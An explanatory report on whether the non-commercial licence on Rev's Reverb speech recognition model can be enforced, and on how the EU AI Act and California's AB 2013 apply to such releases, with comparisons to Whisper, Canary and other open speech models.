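The first US appeals court to rule on AI training rejected the fair use defence. Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) reported that on 29 September 2026 a federal court in Philadelphia upheld a win for Thomson Reuters, an information company, against Ross Intelligence. Ross had trained a legal search engine on thousands of headnotes (short summaries of points of law in court opinions) from Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. The trial judge had found that this use was not transformative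 because Ross was developing a competing research tool.

The appeals court's reasoning was still under seal when it announced the result, and Ross's product did not generate new content, so how the case applies to models like ChatGPT is still open to argument. Speech recognition may be closer to Ross's search engine. A company that trained a transcription model on podcasts could argue that the model doesn't replace the podcasts or compete with their makers. But if a rival trained on Rev's transcripts to sell transcription, Rev could compare itself to Thomson Reuters. The same recording could therefore lead to two different disputes, one with the speaker and one with the company that transcribed it.

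If fair use covers the training, an NC licence on the data does not restrict it. If fair use does not cover it, a company that trained for profit on NC recordings would have exceeded the licence and could owe damages. The ruling against Ross concerned a developer's use of someone else's material. It did not settle whether someone who downloads a finished model also needs the data owner's permission.

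How the developer got the data may matter too. Creative Commons' *Copyright and Generative AI* (2026) explains that the law may treat pirated datasets, or material obtained by bypassing a paywall, differently from data obtained lawfully. In the Suno ruling, for example, the Munich court applied American law, including fair use, to the training in the United States. It found that Suno lacked lawful access because it had got around YouTube's download restrictions. American courts don't have to follow a German court's reading of their law, but developers who build speech datasets from YouTube may face a similar risk. Even if the site's terms don't pass to the model as a condition of use, breaking them could weaken the developer's defence.

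### Limits by contract

Contracts can restrict uses that copyright law allows. The owner of a speech dataset could give the recordings only to people who promise to keep any model trained on them non-commercial. Unless a local law overrides it, that promise could be binding even where copyright law allows training without permission, and even if the model's weights contain no copy of the recordings.

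A contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. If a laboratory promised a dataset's owner that it would limit how its model could be used, then released the model under Apache 2.0, the owner could sue the laboratory for breach. A start-up using the model would usually be free to continue, because it had promised the owner nothing. The laboratory could avoid this by putting the limit in the model's licence, so that the start-up had to agree to it too.

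Similarly, a Rev customer who had agreed only to in-house training could complain to Rev about Reverb's release, but could not use that agreement to stop a third party from running the model. Rev can enforce its ban on commercial use against a third party only if that party accepted Rev's licence or Rev owns some right in the weights.

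## Can the limits on a published model be enforced?

Suppose two companies use Reverb to caption videos for paying clients. One downloaded the model from Rev's page and accepted the licence. The other found a reposted copy with no terms attached. Rev forbids both uses, but it has a much stronger claim against the first company. To stop the second, it would probably need a property right in the weights, which it may not have.

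*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) sets out the case for doubting that AI developers' terms of use can be enforced under American law. At the time, people were openly breaking these terms, but no developer had sued for damages or an injunction.

### Copyright in the weights

Copyright would suit Rev best because it binds everyone. A company that copied the weights without permission would infringe, no matter where it got them. American courts have enforced open source software licences under copyright law by treating their terms as conditions of the permission to copy.

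Henderson and Lemley think that copyright usually doesn't protect model weights. American copyright law requires a human author, and in 2023 the US Copyright Office compared prompting an image generator to instructing a commissioned artist, where the machine decides how to carry out the instructions. Training gives people similarly indirect control over the weights. Rev's staff chose the recordings and the design, but none of them decided that a particular weight should be 0.1 rather than 1.2. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and a set of weights is arguably a procedure for turning audio into text.

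A developer could reply that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though people rarely write or read it. Someone who downloads Reverb copies the whole file, as a software pirate does. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of text that a programmer wrote, whereas the weights are not a translation of any such text. Rev could not rely on the cost of training either, because American copyright depends on originality, not effort.

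Rev might have a better argument based on its choice of training data. A creative selection can have its own copyright, even if its creator does not own the individual items. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this helps developers who collect whatever they can find online. Rev's case is a little stronger, because it picked recordings from its own library and used two styles of transcript. But any copyright in the selection would cover the corpus, which Rev has not published. To extend it to the weights, Rev would have to show that the weights are substantially similar to the corpus or contain copies of material it owns. Arguing that the weights contain copies would also help any customer or speaker who wanted to prove that Reverb contains their recording.

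Copyright in the software that runs the model is more secure, but Rev released that code under Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use.

The Open Source Initiative takes no position on whether copyright covers model parameters. Its definition of open source AI asks for approved "terms" for parameters, not a "license", because it is not yet clear which legal tool would apply. This uncertainty matters much less for permissive releases. If Rev released the weights under Apache 2.0 and copyright turned out not to cover them, users would lose nothing. Without copyright, restrictive licences and licences that require people to share their improvements would lose their main means of enforcement.

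Meta came close to testing whether such limits can be enforced in March 2023, when it sent GitHub copyright takedown notices for unofficial copies of its Llama model. Henderson and Lemley report that Meta gave up as the copies spread and people began to contest the notices.

### Who has agreed to Rev's terms?

Contract law does not require Rev to own anything, but contracts bind only the people who make them.

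Rev tries to bind everyone who uses its model. Clause 1.1 of its licence applies the terms to every copy, whatever its source, and under clause 1.2 anyone who accesses or uses the model accepts them. This works reasonably well on Rev's own download page, where users have to accept its conditions. The reasoning is circular for someone who has never seen the licence, because clause 1.2 has no effect on them until they have a contract with Rev. Most American courts require at least reasonable notice of the terms.

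Two reposted copies on Hugging Face show how much the licence notice can vary. The one from csukuangfj links to Rev's original and states that the licence is non-commercial. A company that read this and used the model commercially anyway would find it hard to claim ignorance, though it could still argue that nobody had asked it to agree to the terms.

The other copy is openspeech's *revai-models*. It has a 150-byte README and two folders, v1 and v2, which match the version numbers of Rev's diarization models. There is no separate licence file at the top level. That does not prove a breach, because each folder could contain the licence, the README could link to it, or Rev could have given permission. But someone who received only the weights from one folder might not know that Rev had set any limits.

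Rev's licence requires users to pass on its terms, so Rev could sue a user who reposted the model without them. It might struggle to identify that user, because everyone downloads the same files. The user might also be a student who couldn't pay damages, while the company profiting from the copy had never agreed to the licence.

The limit on transcripts is even harder to enforce against outsiders. A publisher that buys a transcript from a freelancer would normally have no obligation to Rev, even if the freelancer broke the licence by making it.

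### Can copyright law override the contract?

Even a clear agreement may be unenforceable in the United States. Contract law is mostly state law, and federal copyright law overrides, or preempts, state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Henderson and Lemley argue that preemption should also apply to material without copyright, because otherwise companies could use standard terms to control what Congress left free for everyone.

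Courts disagree about how far this goes. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago enforced a ban on commercial use of a database of telephone listings. The judges reasoned that a contract affects only the people who make it, so it is not equivalent to copyright. The case is the best precedent for Rev because the term was very similar to Rev's own and the listings themselves had no copyright.

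The federal appeals court in New York took a different view in 2022. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of breaching the site's terms by copying its transcriptions. Genius did not own the lyrics, and the court held that its contract claim was an attempt to control copying, which is a matter for copyright law. In 2024, Judge William Alsup in California rejected a similar claim by the social network X against Bright Data, a company that had collected public posts and sold the data. He objected to X creating a private copyright system through terms it imposed on hundreds of millions of users, and distinguished those terms from a contract negotiated by two sophisticated companies. Rev's paid licences would therefore probably be safer from this kind of challenge than its free one.

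Henderson and Lemley think non-commercial terms are more likely to be enforced than bans on building a competing product. A non-commercial licence resembles a requirement to pay for commercial use, and most courts enforce promises to pay. But it also lets the developer refuse to license the model to a competitor at any price, as Rev's licence does.

Rev's licence requires all disputes to go to a federal court in western Texas. Henderson and Lemley cite a 2017 survey that lists the appeals court for that region among those that follow *ProCD*. In 1988, however, the same appeals court refused to enforce a licence term that banned decompiling software, or working back from the finished program to its code. Rev would have a reasonable chance against the company that accepted its terms, but the case could be slow and expensive.

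Rev might not win much by suing. Damages for breach of contract usually cover what the claimant lost, which here might be the price of a licence. If the company had captioned 50,000 hours of video, a licence would have cost $10,000 at Rev's launch price for self-hosting, far less than a federal lawsuit normally costs. A court order barring the company from using the model could be worth more to Rev than damages.

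### Database rights and trade secrets

In the European Union, a 1996 directive protects databases that took a substantial investment to assemble, check or present, even if the work was not creative. Like copyright, this right binds people who never agreed to a contract. But the directive defines a database as a collection of independent items that people can access individually, and model weights fit that definition poorly because a single weight means nothing without the others. Rev's corpus fits much better, but people who download Reverb do not receive the corpus. Rev probably could not claim the right anyway, because it is generally reserved for makers based in the EU. A French developer such as Mistral could try to claim it. The United States has no equivalent right.

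Trade secret law protects valuable information only while its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Rev can still use this law to protect the corpus, but not the weights, because it published them and let users share copies. Laws against hacking and bypassing digital locks are also unlikely to help, because Rev gave people the files.

| Legal ground | Does it bind the company that accepted Rev's terms? | Does it bind the company with the reposted copy? | Main difficulty for Rev |
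|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Yes, if it exists | Yes, if it exists | The weights may have no human author |
| Contract | Yes | Only if it had notice of the terms and accepted them | Copyright law may override the limit |
| EU database right | Yes, if it exists | Yes, if it exists | Weights are not independent items, and Rev is American |
| Trade secrecy | No | No | Rev published the weights |

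### How often the terms get lost

Researchers at Queen's University in Canada have twice measured what happens to licences as people build on each other's work. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, collected licence information for about 365,000 datasets and 1.6 million models. They then searched GitHub for Python programs that used any of 9,112 popular models, and analysed the code to exclude programs that mentioned a model without running it. This left about 136,000 software projects.

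Only 20.7% of non-commercial labels carried over from a dataset to a model trained on it, and only 6.7% from a model to an application that used it. The researchers also found a licence conflict in 35.5% of the links between a model and an application, but that figure depends heavily on the rules they used to decide which licences were incompatible.

| Rules for finding conflicts | Dataset to model | Model to application |
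|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 17.5% | 35.5% |
| Based on the EU's licensing tool | 12.1% | 3.2% |
| From an earlier study of AI models | 1.4% | 1.1% |

The researchers' own rules include the special terms of AI licences, such as bans on surveillance. Applications are supposed to pass these terms on, and permissively licensed applications that dropped them account for 85% of the conflicts in the last column. Only about 10% of these conflicts involve a non-commercial model in a permissively licensed application.

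Not all of those cases are breaches. An application's licence normally covers its own code, and the model can stay under separate terms. Rev itself releases Apache 2.0 code that runs non-commercial weights, so its repository could look like a conflict in such a count. A student who publishes a free program under the MIT licence and uses it only for research may also be complying with a model's non-commercial terms. But a company that uses a model privately would not appear in the data.

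A follow-up study, *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), traced 232,270 complete chains from a dataset through a model to an application. Permissive terms survived the whole chain 95.1% of the time, but every category of licence with stronger obligations survived less than 7% of the time. The study found 89 models trained on wukong100m, a dataset that bans commercial use and derivatives, and none carried those restrictions forward. An application called ai-gradio used SOLAR, a non-commercial language model, but declared no licence of its own, so a business would not learn of the limit from its label.

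The second study has the same difficulty with labels, and it covers only models whose developers listed their training data, about 7% of those on Hugging Face. This excludes Reverb, whose corpus is private. These figures do not show how many people break Rev's terms, but they suggest that later users will often never see the original limit, which weakens any argument that they agreed to it. Jewitt and colleagues warn rights holders that a restrictive licence does not by itself enforce its terms.

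### Cursor and Kimi K2.5

A model's developer may get what it wants without going to court if the public finds out how another company has used the model. In March 2026, the American company Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, launched Composer 2 without mentioning that it had built the model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reports that within hours a developer called Fynn intercepted a request from Cursor's software and found Kimi's name in the model's identifier. His post got 2.6 million views.

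Cursor confirmed the same day that it had built Composer 2 on Kimi. It said about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into the Kimi base and the rest into its own training. Its co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that the launch post should have mentioned Kimi, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). He promised to name the base of the next model.

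K2.5's licence, which a user quoted on Hacker News, has the same rule as K2's about displaying the model's name in large commercial products. Cursor had about 50,000 business customers and was discussing a valuation of around $50 billion, so it probably earned more than the rule's threshold of $20 million a month. VentureBeat suggested that Cursor might not have been complying.

In a post quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and explained that Cursor had access through the hosting company Fireworks AI, under "an authorized commercial partnership". That agreement may have replaced the display rule with other terms, so the episode is not clear evidence of a breach. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor used the same Moonshot model as the base for its successor model, Composer 2.5.

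Publicity therefore achieved quickly what might have taken a lawsuit years, but only because Cursor's software revealed the model's name. A newspaper that used Reverb to transcribe interviews on its own computers would send no requests over the internet that could reveal the model's name, so Rev would probably learn of it only if an employee told someone.

### Coqui's missing seller

A non-commercial licence can also outlast the company that sells exceptions to it. In September 2023, the start-up Coqui released XTTS, a model that reads text aloud in 13 languages and can imitate a person's voice. Coqui wrote its own licence, which allows only non-commercial use of the model and its outputs. Coqui called the licence's terms "strict obligations and conditions", so that a breach could count as both a breach of contract and copyright infringement.

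In the Hugging Face thread *License*, a user called mrfakename asked whether Coqui might eventually choose a permissive licence. Coqui's staff replied that they had no such plans and that businesses should email the licensing address or use the company's paid service. Coqui announced its closure in January 2024. Analytics India Magazine reported that its models would stay available on GitHub and Hugging Face, so people could still download XTTS, but a company that wanted to use it commercially had nobody to ask for a licence. In another Hugging Face thread, *license for commerce*, a user called lyangas wrote that emails to both of Coqui's addresses went unanswered. In June 2026, Local AI Master's *Is XTTS v2 / Coqui TTS Free for Commercial Use?* still advised readers that no one was left to sell them a licence.

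Coqui's closure did not cancel the restriction. Any rights it had in the model could have passed to a creditor, a buyer or its former owners, and one of them could object years later. If Henderson and Lemley are right about copyright, a business that got the weights from someone else may be free to use them, but it would be relying on an untested argument. A cautious company would choose another model, even though a lawsuit is unlikely and the company might have gladly paid Coqui to use this one.

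Reverb's users face the same risk, because Rev's licence has no end date and only Rev can grant exceptions. Developers could avoid this risk by promising to release the weights under an open licence after a fixed period, or if they go out of business. Some software companies already make a similar promise by using the Business Source License, which becomes an open source licence after four years at most.

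### Why companies comply anyway

Even if a company's lawyers doubt that Rev would win in court, free use usually isn't worth the risk of a dispute when paid use costs 20 cents an hour. Defending a lawsuit can ruin a small company before any final judgment. Jewitt and colleagues cite Ross Intelligence, a legal search start-up that had to shut down because of the cost of defending itself against a lawsuit by Thomson Reuters.

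Customers add to the pressure to comply with a licence. A broadcaster that buys captioning software will often require the supplier to promise that it has the rights to everything in the product, and to cover any losses if it doesn't. A start-up that had built its product on a free copy of Reverb could not safely make that promise. An investor or potential buyer of the start-up could ask for the same assurance, and doubts about the licence might cost it far more than Rev's fee.

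These checks are less reliable for models than for ordinary software. Many companies use programs such as Black Duck to trace the licences of the software components in their products. According to Jewitt and colleagues, no existing tool can do this automatically along a whole chain of datasets, models and applications. A reviewer might therefore approve Rev's Apache-licensed code without noticing that the weights have different terms.

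Restrictive terms also mainly constrain people who try to follow them. Henderson and Lemley worry that such terms discourage honest research without stopping people who are willing to ignore them. For example, a rival's researcher who is unsure whether Rev's licence allows a published comparison may not publish one, while someone who sells captions under a false name has little to fear.

Rev may find this acceptable. Its largest potential customers, such as broadcasters and law firms, are the most likely to have lawyers who read licences. A hobbyist who uses Reverb in breach of its licence to caption 100 hours of ad-supported video costs Rev at most $20 in lost fees.

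## What do disclosure laws and open-source exemptions ask of such a release?

Rev's licence puts duties on people who use Reverb, while the European Union's AI Act and California's AB 2013 require some developers to publish information about their training data, even if they give the model away. Reverb is probably too specialized for the European rules, and California's law may not cover its kind of AI. A more versatile model trained on similar private recordings would fall under both laws, and a non-commercial licence would give its developer more duties in Europe.

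### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and which other companies can build into many different products. Large language models are the typical example. The duties fall on the model's "provider", usually the company that developed it and first made it available in the EU under its own name. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists what a provider must do:

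- Keep technical documentation about the model and its training, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.
- Give information to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs from data mining.
- Publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training.
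- Appoint a representative in the EU, if the provider is based elsewhere.

Providers of free and open-source models do not have to produce the two sets of documentation or appoint a representative, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary. The European Commission explains in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) that an open release does not necessarily reveal much about the training data or how the developer complied with copyright law.

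The open-source exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI amended the Act, mainly to postpone the rules for high-risk systems such as hiring software. According to the law firm Cooley, the duties for general-purpose models did not change. The amended text, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, still gives providers until 2 August 2027 to bring models they put on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

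### Is Reverb a general-purpose model?

As a rule of thumb, the Commission considers a model general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers use roughly that much computation to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

Rev has not published a figure for Reverb, but the Commission's guidelines give a formula for estimating one:

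operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The six comes from the way training works. For each token, the model does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A speech recognition model takes in audio, so short slices of sound, called frames, can stand in for tokens. Encoders like Reverb's often reduce each second of audio to about 25 frames. Assuming that rate, and using the parameter count of 280 million from Bhandari and colleagues, the estimate is:

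200,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 25 frames = 1.8 × 10¹⁰ frames

6 × 280 million × 1.8 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 3 × 10¹⁹ operations for each pass through the corpus

Rev would have had to train on the corpus about 3,300 times to reach the 10²³ threshold. It has not disclosed how many passes it made, but even 100 passes with 600 million parameters, the larger count in its announcement, would come to about 6.5 × 10²¹, a fifteenth of the threshold.

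The formula is only approximate here. The Commission offers it for large language models, and it counts every parameter as used on every frame, although Reverb's decoder processes pieces of text. The real frame rate could also be higher or lower than assumed. But none of these assumptions is likely to throw the estimate off by a factor of 15, let alone 3,300.

Reverb falls outside the rules more because of its narrow purpose than because of the amount of computation used to train it. The guidelines give the example of a model trained specifically to transcribe speech, using 10²⁴ operations. That model passes the numerical test, because it produces text and its training used ten times the threshold. The European Commission nevertheless concludes that it is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it can do competently. On that view, Rev could train Reverb for thousands of times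 longer and still have none of these duties. The diarization models are even narrower. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Act itself defines a general-purpose model as one that can perform a wide range of tasks.

Rev could still have some duties for Reverb under another part of the Act. Suppose a company builds Reverb into software that scores job interviews, which would probably be a high-risk use. The supplier of a model used in such a system must agree in writing with the system's maker on the information and technical access the maker needs. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, confirms that this duty does not apply to people who publish components other than general-purpose models under a free and open-source licence. Rev's licence would probably not qualify. The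 company would need a paid licence from Rev anyway, and that contract could include the required agreement. For hiring software, these rules apply from 2 December 2027.

### Which licences qualify for the exemption?

A general-purpose model qualifies for the open-source exemption only if its licence lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it. The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The European Commission gives four examples of terms that disqualify a licence:

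- a limit to non-commercial or research use
- a ban on distributing the model or its components
- an extra licence for products with more than a certain number of users
- a separate commercial licence for specific uses

Rev's free licence would not qualify for the open-source exemption because it limits commercial use. The way Rev earns money from the model would be a separate obstacle, because the provider must not charge for access or use. The Commission counts dual licensing as charging if academics use a model for free and businesses have to pay, which is very close to what Rev does.

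The revenue thresholds in Moonshot's and MiniMax's licences would probably rule out the exemption too. The Commission's examples mention user numbers, not revenue, but they also include payment for "use over a certain scale" as a form of monetisation. Moonshot's rule for companies that sell model access also looks like a separate licence for a specific use. The MIT licence that DeepSeek and Zhipu use has no such terms, but a model released under it would still lose the exemption if it posed a systemic risk.

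Changing the licence to Apache 2.0 might not be enough to qualify a company in Rev's position for the open-source exemption. The Commission treats a requirement to hand over personal data, such as Rev's contact form, like a price, unless the developer uses the data only for the model's security and gains nothing commercially. A company that passed the details to its sales team would therefore lose the exemption, even with an open licence.

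Rev could still earn money from the model in other ways. The Commission accepts optional paid support and premium versions with extra features, as long as the open model remains free and fully usable. For example, Rev could publish its research model under Apache 2.0 and sell the production pipeline, although competitors could then use the research model to sell transcription.

This test differs from the Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) in two ways. The Commission does not require a developer to publish training code or a detailed description of the data before it treats the model as open source. It also accepts licences that forbid particularly dangerous uses, if the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out certain users unfairly, whereas the OSAID requires permission for any purpose. A general-purpose model with as little data documentation as Reverb could therefore qualify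 for the EU exemption without meeting the OSAID.

### A larger model on Reverb's terms

A hypothetical American transcription company trains a model with 10²⁴ operations, partly on its customers' recordings. The model can transcribe, summarize and translate a meeting, answer questions about it and draft a follow-up email. In December 2026, the company puts the weights on Hugging Face under Rev's licence and offers businesses a paid licence.

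The Act would still cover the model if the company gave the weights away. The rules cover free supply "in the course of a commercial activity", and the company is releasing the model partly to find paying customers. The "non-commercial" label only describes what users may do with the model. Uploading a model to a public repository can count as putting it on the EU market, and the company, not Hugging Face, would be the provider.

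| Duty | On Reverb's terms | Under Apache 2.0, with no contact form |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the AI Office | Required | Not required |
| Information for companies that build on the model | Required | Not required |
| Representative in the EU | Required | Not required |
| Copyright policy | Required | Required |
| Public summary of training content | Required | Required |

An open licence gives everyone more freedom to use a model, but the exemption may leave businesses that rely on it knowing less about where the recordings used to train it came from. According to the European Commission, providers should tell companies that build on a model the type and provenance of its training data and how they curated it. Under Reverb's current terms, the company would have to give its business customers this information, but it could stop if it switched to Apache 2.0.

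But the stricter duties would not make that information public. The AI Office must protect trade secrets in the documents it receives, and the other set of documents is for companies that integrate the model into AI systems. A researcher who downloaded the weights to study them would have to rely on the published summary.

The law firm Paul, Weiss reports that the Commission published a template for these summaries on 24 July 2025. If customers' recordings made up a large part of the corpus, a summary that left them out could hardly be "sufficiently detailed". The company would probably have to disclose that it had trained on files uploaded for transcription and describe them in general terms. An entry might read "audio and transcripts from customers of our transcription service, mainly interviews, meetings and podcasts in English". The company would not have to publish the recordings, and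 a summary at this level of detail would not name customers or speakers.

Even one such sentence would reveal more about the sources than the Reverb paper does. It would tell the journalist in the earlier example that the company trained on files like his, though not whether those files included the voice of the nurse he interviewed.

If the company had instead released the model in October 2024, as Rev did with Reverb, it would have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission would not expect it to retrain the model if information about the data no longer existed or would be disproportionately hard to recover, but the company would have to disclose and justify those gaps in its summary and copyright policy.

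The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could face a fine of up to €15 million. The Commission can also demand information, evaluate a model and require the provider to recall it from the market.

A developer might prefer to exclude the EU from its licence, as MiniMax did with its video model H3. If the exclusion is clear and another company builds the model into a product for the EU, that company becomes the provider and takes on the duties, which might include describing training data it has never seen.

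### California's training data law

California enacted AB 2013 in September 2024. The text in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) covers anyone who develops or substantially modifies a generative AI system or service for public use, including companies, individuals and government agencies. For systems released since the start of 2022, developers had to post documentation about their training data on their websites by 1 January 2026. They must also post it before each later release or substantial modification.

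AB 2013 applies whether or not users pay, and has no exemption for open source models, research releases or small developers. It exempts only systems whose sole purpose is either security and integrity or flying aircraft, and systems built for defence or national security that only federal bodies can use. The law sets no fine of its own.

Someone who adapts an existing model is also more likely to fall under California's law than under the EU rules. In the EU, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. In California, fine-tuning counts as a substantial modification if it materially changes what the model does or how well it does it. A university that fine-tuned a large language model on 50 hours of lectures and released it to the public could therefore have to describe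 those lectures under California's law but not under the EU rules.

Developers must provide a "high-level summary" of their datasets that covers at least twelve points. The table compares these points with what Bhandari and colleagues published about Reverb's speech recognition corpus.

| AB 2013 requires | In the Reverb paper? |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | In part: Rev's own dataset, with no account of where the recordings came from |
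| How the data serves the system's purpose | Yes |
| Number of data points, which may be a range | Yes, in hours |
| Types of data or labels | Yes: verbatim and non-verbatim transcripts |
| Whether any data is under copyright, trademark or patent | No |
| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | No |
| Whether it includes personal information | No |
| Whether it includes aggregate consumer information (data about groups, with identities removed) | No |
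| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | Yes, in outline |
| When the data was collected | No |
| When the developer first used it | No |
| Whether the developer used synthetic data | In part: people transcribed all the audio |

Rev could give several of the missing answers in a word or two. Confirming that the recordings include personal information, for example, would not help a competitor build a better model. The collection dates would be more useful to customers, who could use them to work out which version of Rev's terms had applied to the recordings.

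### Is a transcript synthetic content?

AB 2013 defines generative AI as AI that can generate "derived synthetic content", such as text or audio, that "emulates the structure and characteristics" of the AI's training data. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) emphasizes the part about emulating training data.

Reverb fits that part well. It learned from transcripts and writes new ones in the same styles, and the law lists text among its examples. A court that focused on the form of the output could decide that Reverb qualifies.

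The "synthetic" requirement is harder for a transcript to meet. When the nurse describes her hospital and Reverb writes down her words, the content is hers, and the model is supposed to add nothing. People would ordinarily call an interview synthetic if a chatbot had invented it, but not if a model had only transcribed it.

The bill's history gives this narrower reading some support. An analysis for the California Assembly describes an earlier version that covered developers of any AI system or service. Legislators later limited the bill to generative AI, so they evidently meant to leave some systems out. But transcription need not be one of them, because the change excluded systems that score loan applications or recommend films in any case.

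Rev also appears to take the narrower view. It promises not to train generative AI on customers' content, which would make no sense if speech recognition were generative. But the promise is on a company support page, and its wording doesn't determine what a statute means.

Reverb probably falls outside AB 2013, but this is less certain than its exclusion from the European rules. The European Commission accepts that a transcription model generates text but excludes it because it can do only one thing. California has no such test, so a model that only transcribes would have to comply if its transcripts counted as synthetic content. The general-purpose model in the earlier example would clearly be covered because it can draft emails and summaries.

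### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI sued in December 2025 to stop California from enforcing AB 2013 against it. According to *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) by CAIDP, an advocacy group that supports the law, xAI argues that the law takes its trade secrets, violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak, and is too vague. On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continues because xAI had not shown that it was likely to win (PPC Land, 2026).

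xAI appealed. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, replied that the law only requires facts that help consumers choose between products, which he called "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). American courts generally give governments more room to require factual statements from sellers than to compel other kinds of speech. The appeals court heard the case on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported. In the meantime, the law remains in force, and CAIDP notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have both posted disclosures.

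The trade secret claim matters most to companies with private corpora. Such a company could argue that it spent years building its collection and that rivals would benefit from knowing its contents. This would be a reasonable objection to publishing a list of suppliers or the exact rules for filtering transcripts, but a much weaker one to publishing a general description. Rev already advertises the size of its library, so a competitor would learn little from a statement that some of it came from customers.

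The wording of AB 2013 may also let a company avoid even that statement. The law requires companies to disclose the "sources or owners" of their datasets, so a transcription company might name itself as the owner of its corpus. That would be a poor answer, because readers would still not know whose recordings the company had used. A court could find it inadequate, but the company could argue that the text allows it.

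### What developers could still keep private

Neither law would let the nurse look up her interview. Popular AI notes that AB 2013 does not expressly require a searchable list of works. An illustrator may still learn which dataset to check and when the developer collected it. This information would help the nurse less, because her interview was never published and she may not know that the journalist used a transcription service. The journalist knows what he uploaded and when, so he could compare his upload dates with the collection dates and ask the company.

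The required summaries also need not mention consent. A developer in California must disclose whether its data includes personal information and whether it licensed the data, but not whether the people concerned agreed to its use or what the licence terms were. A company could therefore truthfully state that it had licensed its recordings from customers, even if none of the speakers had heard of the company.

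AB 2013 does not require developers to report tests for memorization, although such tests would help people judge how much a disclosed source matters to them. Someone whose recordings are in a corpus may care less about a general description of the data than about whether a stranger could get the model to reproduce her words.

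## How do other open speech models compare?

Rev is unusual among developers of well-known speech recognition models in banning commercial use, but others also keep their training data private. OpenAI, for example, lets anyone build a business on Whisper but has never disclosed which recordings it trained the model on. Other developers publish their data, although many of the people speaking in it never agreed to have their speech used to train a model.

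| Model | Weights licence | Data published? | Source of the data | Training code published? | Commercial use of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverb (Rev) | Rev's non-commercial licence | No | Rev's own human-transcribed recordings | Yes | Needs a paid licence |
| Whisper (OpenAI) | MIT | No | Audio with transcripts from the internet | No | Allowed |
| Canary-1b-v2 (NVIDIA) | CC BY 4.0 | Mostly, as the Granary dataset | Public collections and an in-house set | Yes | Allowed |
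| OLMoASR (Ai2) | Apache 2.0 | Identifiers for finding the recordings | The public internet | Yes | Allowed |
| OWSM (Carnegie Mellon University) | CC BY 4.0 | Scripts for preparing existing collections | 25 speech collections | Yes | Allowed, but some collections have limits |
| Cohere Transcribe | Apache 2.0, with access on request | No | Includes open datasets | No | Allowed |

None of the six uses OpenMDW, a permissive licence for AI models that the Linux Foundation published in 2025. MIT and Apache 2.0 are software licences and CC BY is for creative works, so it is less clear how they apply to weights. OpenMDW covers code, weights, data and documentation in one text, allows commercial use and does not restrict outputs. But it applies only to what a developer releases, so OpenAI could put Whisper under it and still keep the training recordings private.

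### Whisper's undisclosed recordings

OpenAI trained the first version of Whisper, released in 2022, on 680,000 hours of audio. It did not publish the recordings or its code for processing them and training the model. Ngo, Deitke and colleagues (2025) wanted to study how the choice of data affects a model like Whisper, so for *OLMoASR* they had to write their own version of the training process.

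A start-up can therefore sell captions made with Whisper without paying OpenAI. But OpenAI tells podcasters no more than Rev does about whether their episodes are in the training data. In some ways Rev disclosed more, since it published a training script and said that people had transcribed all its audio.

Whisper also affects models with better-documented data. Developers often use an existing model to transcribe audio that has no transcript, then train a new model on the result. NVIDIA relied heavily on these machine-made transcripts for Canary-1b-v2. Whisper sometimes outputs words when nobody is speaking, and in *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3*, Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues (2025) were concerned that their models might have inherited this error. They added 36,000 hours of audio without speech, paired with empty transcripts, to train the models to output nothing when there is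 no speech.

### NVIDIA's change of licence

NVIDIA started with terms similar to Rev's. It released its first Canary model in 2024 under a Creative Commons non-commercial licence, which NVIDIA's *canary-1b* page still listed in May 2026. NVIDIA also offers that model for commercial use under separate terms. But it released Canary-1b-v2 in August 2025 under CC BY 4.0, which lets businesses use the model for free if they give credit.

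NVIDIA can afford to give a model away more easily than Rev can. It mainly sells chips, and its *Canary 1B v2* page says the company optimizes its models for its own hardware, so a free model may bring in customers. Rev sells transcripts, which people with a good free model can make for themselves.

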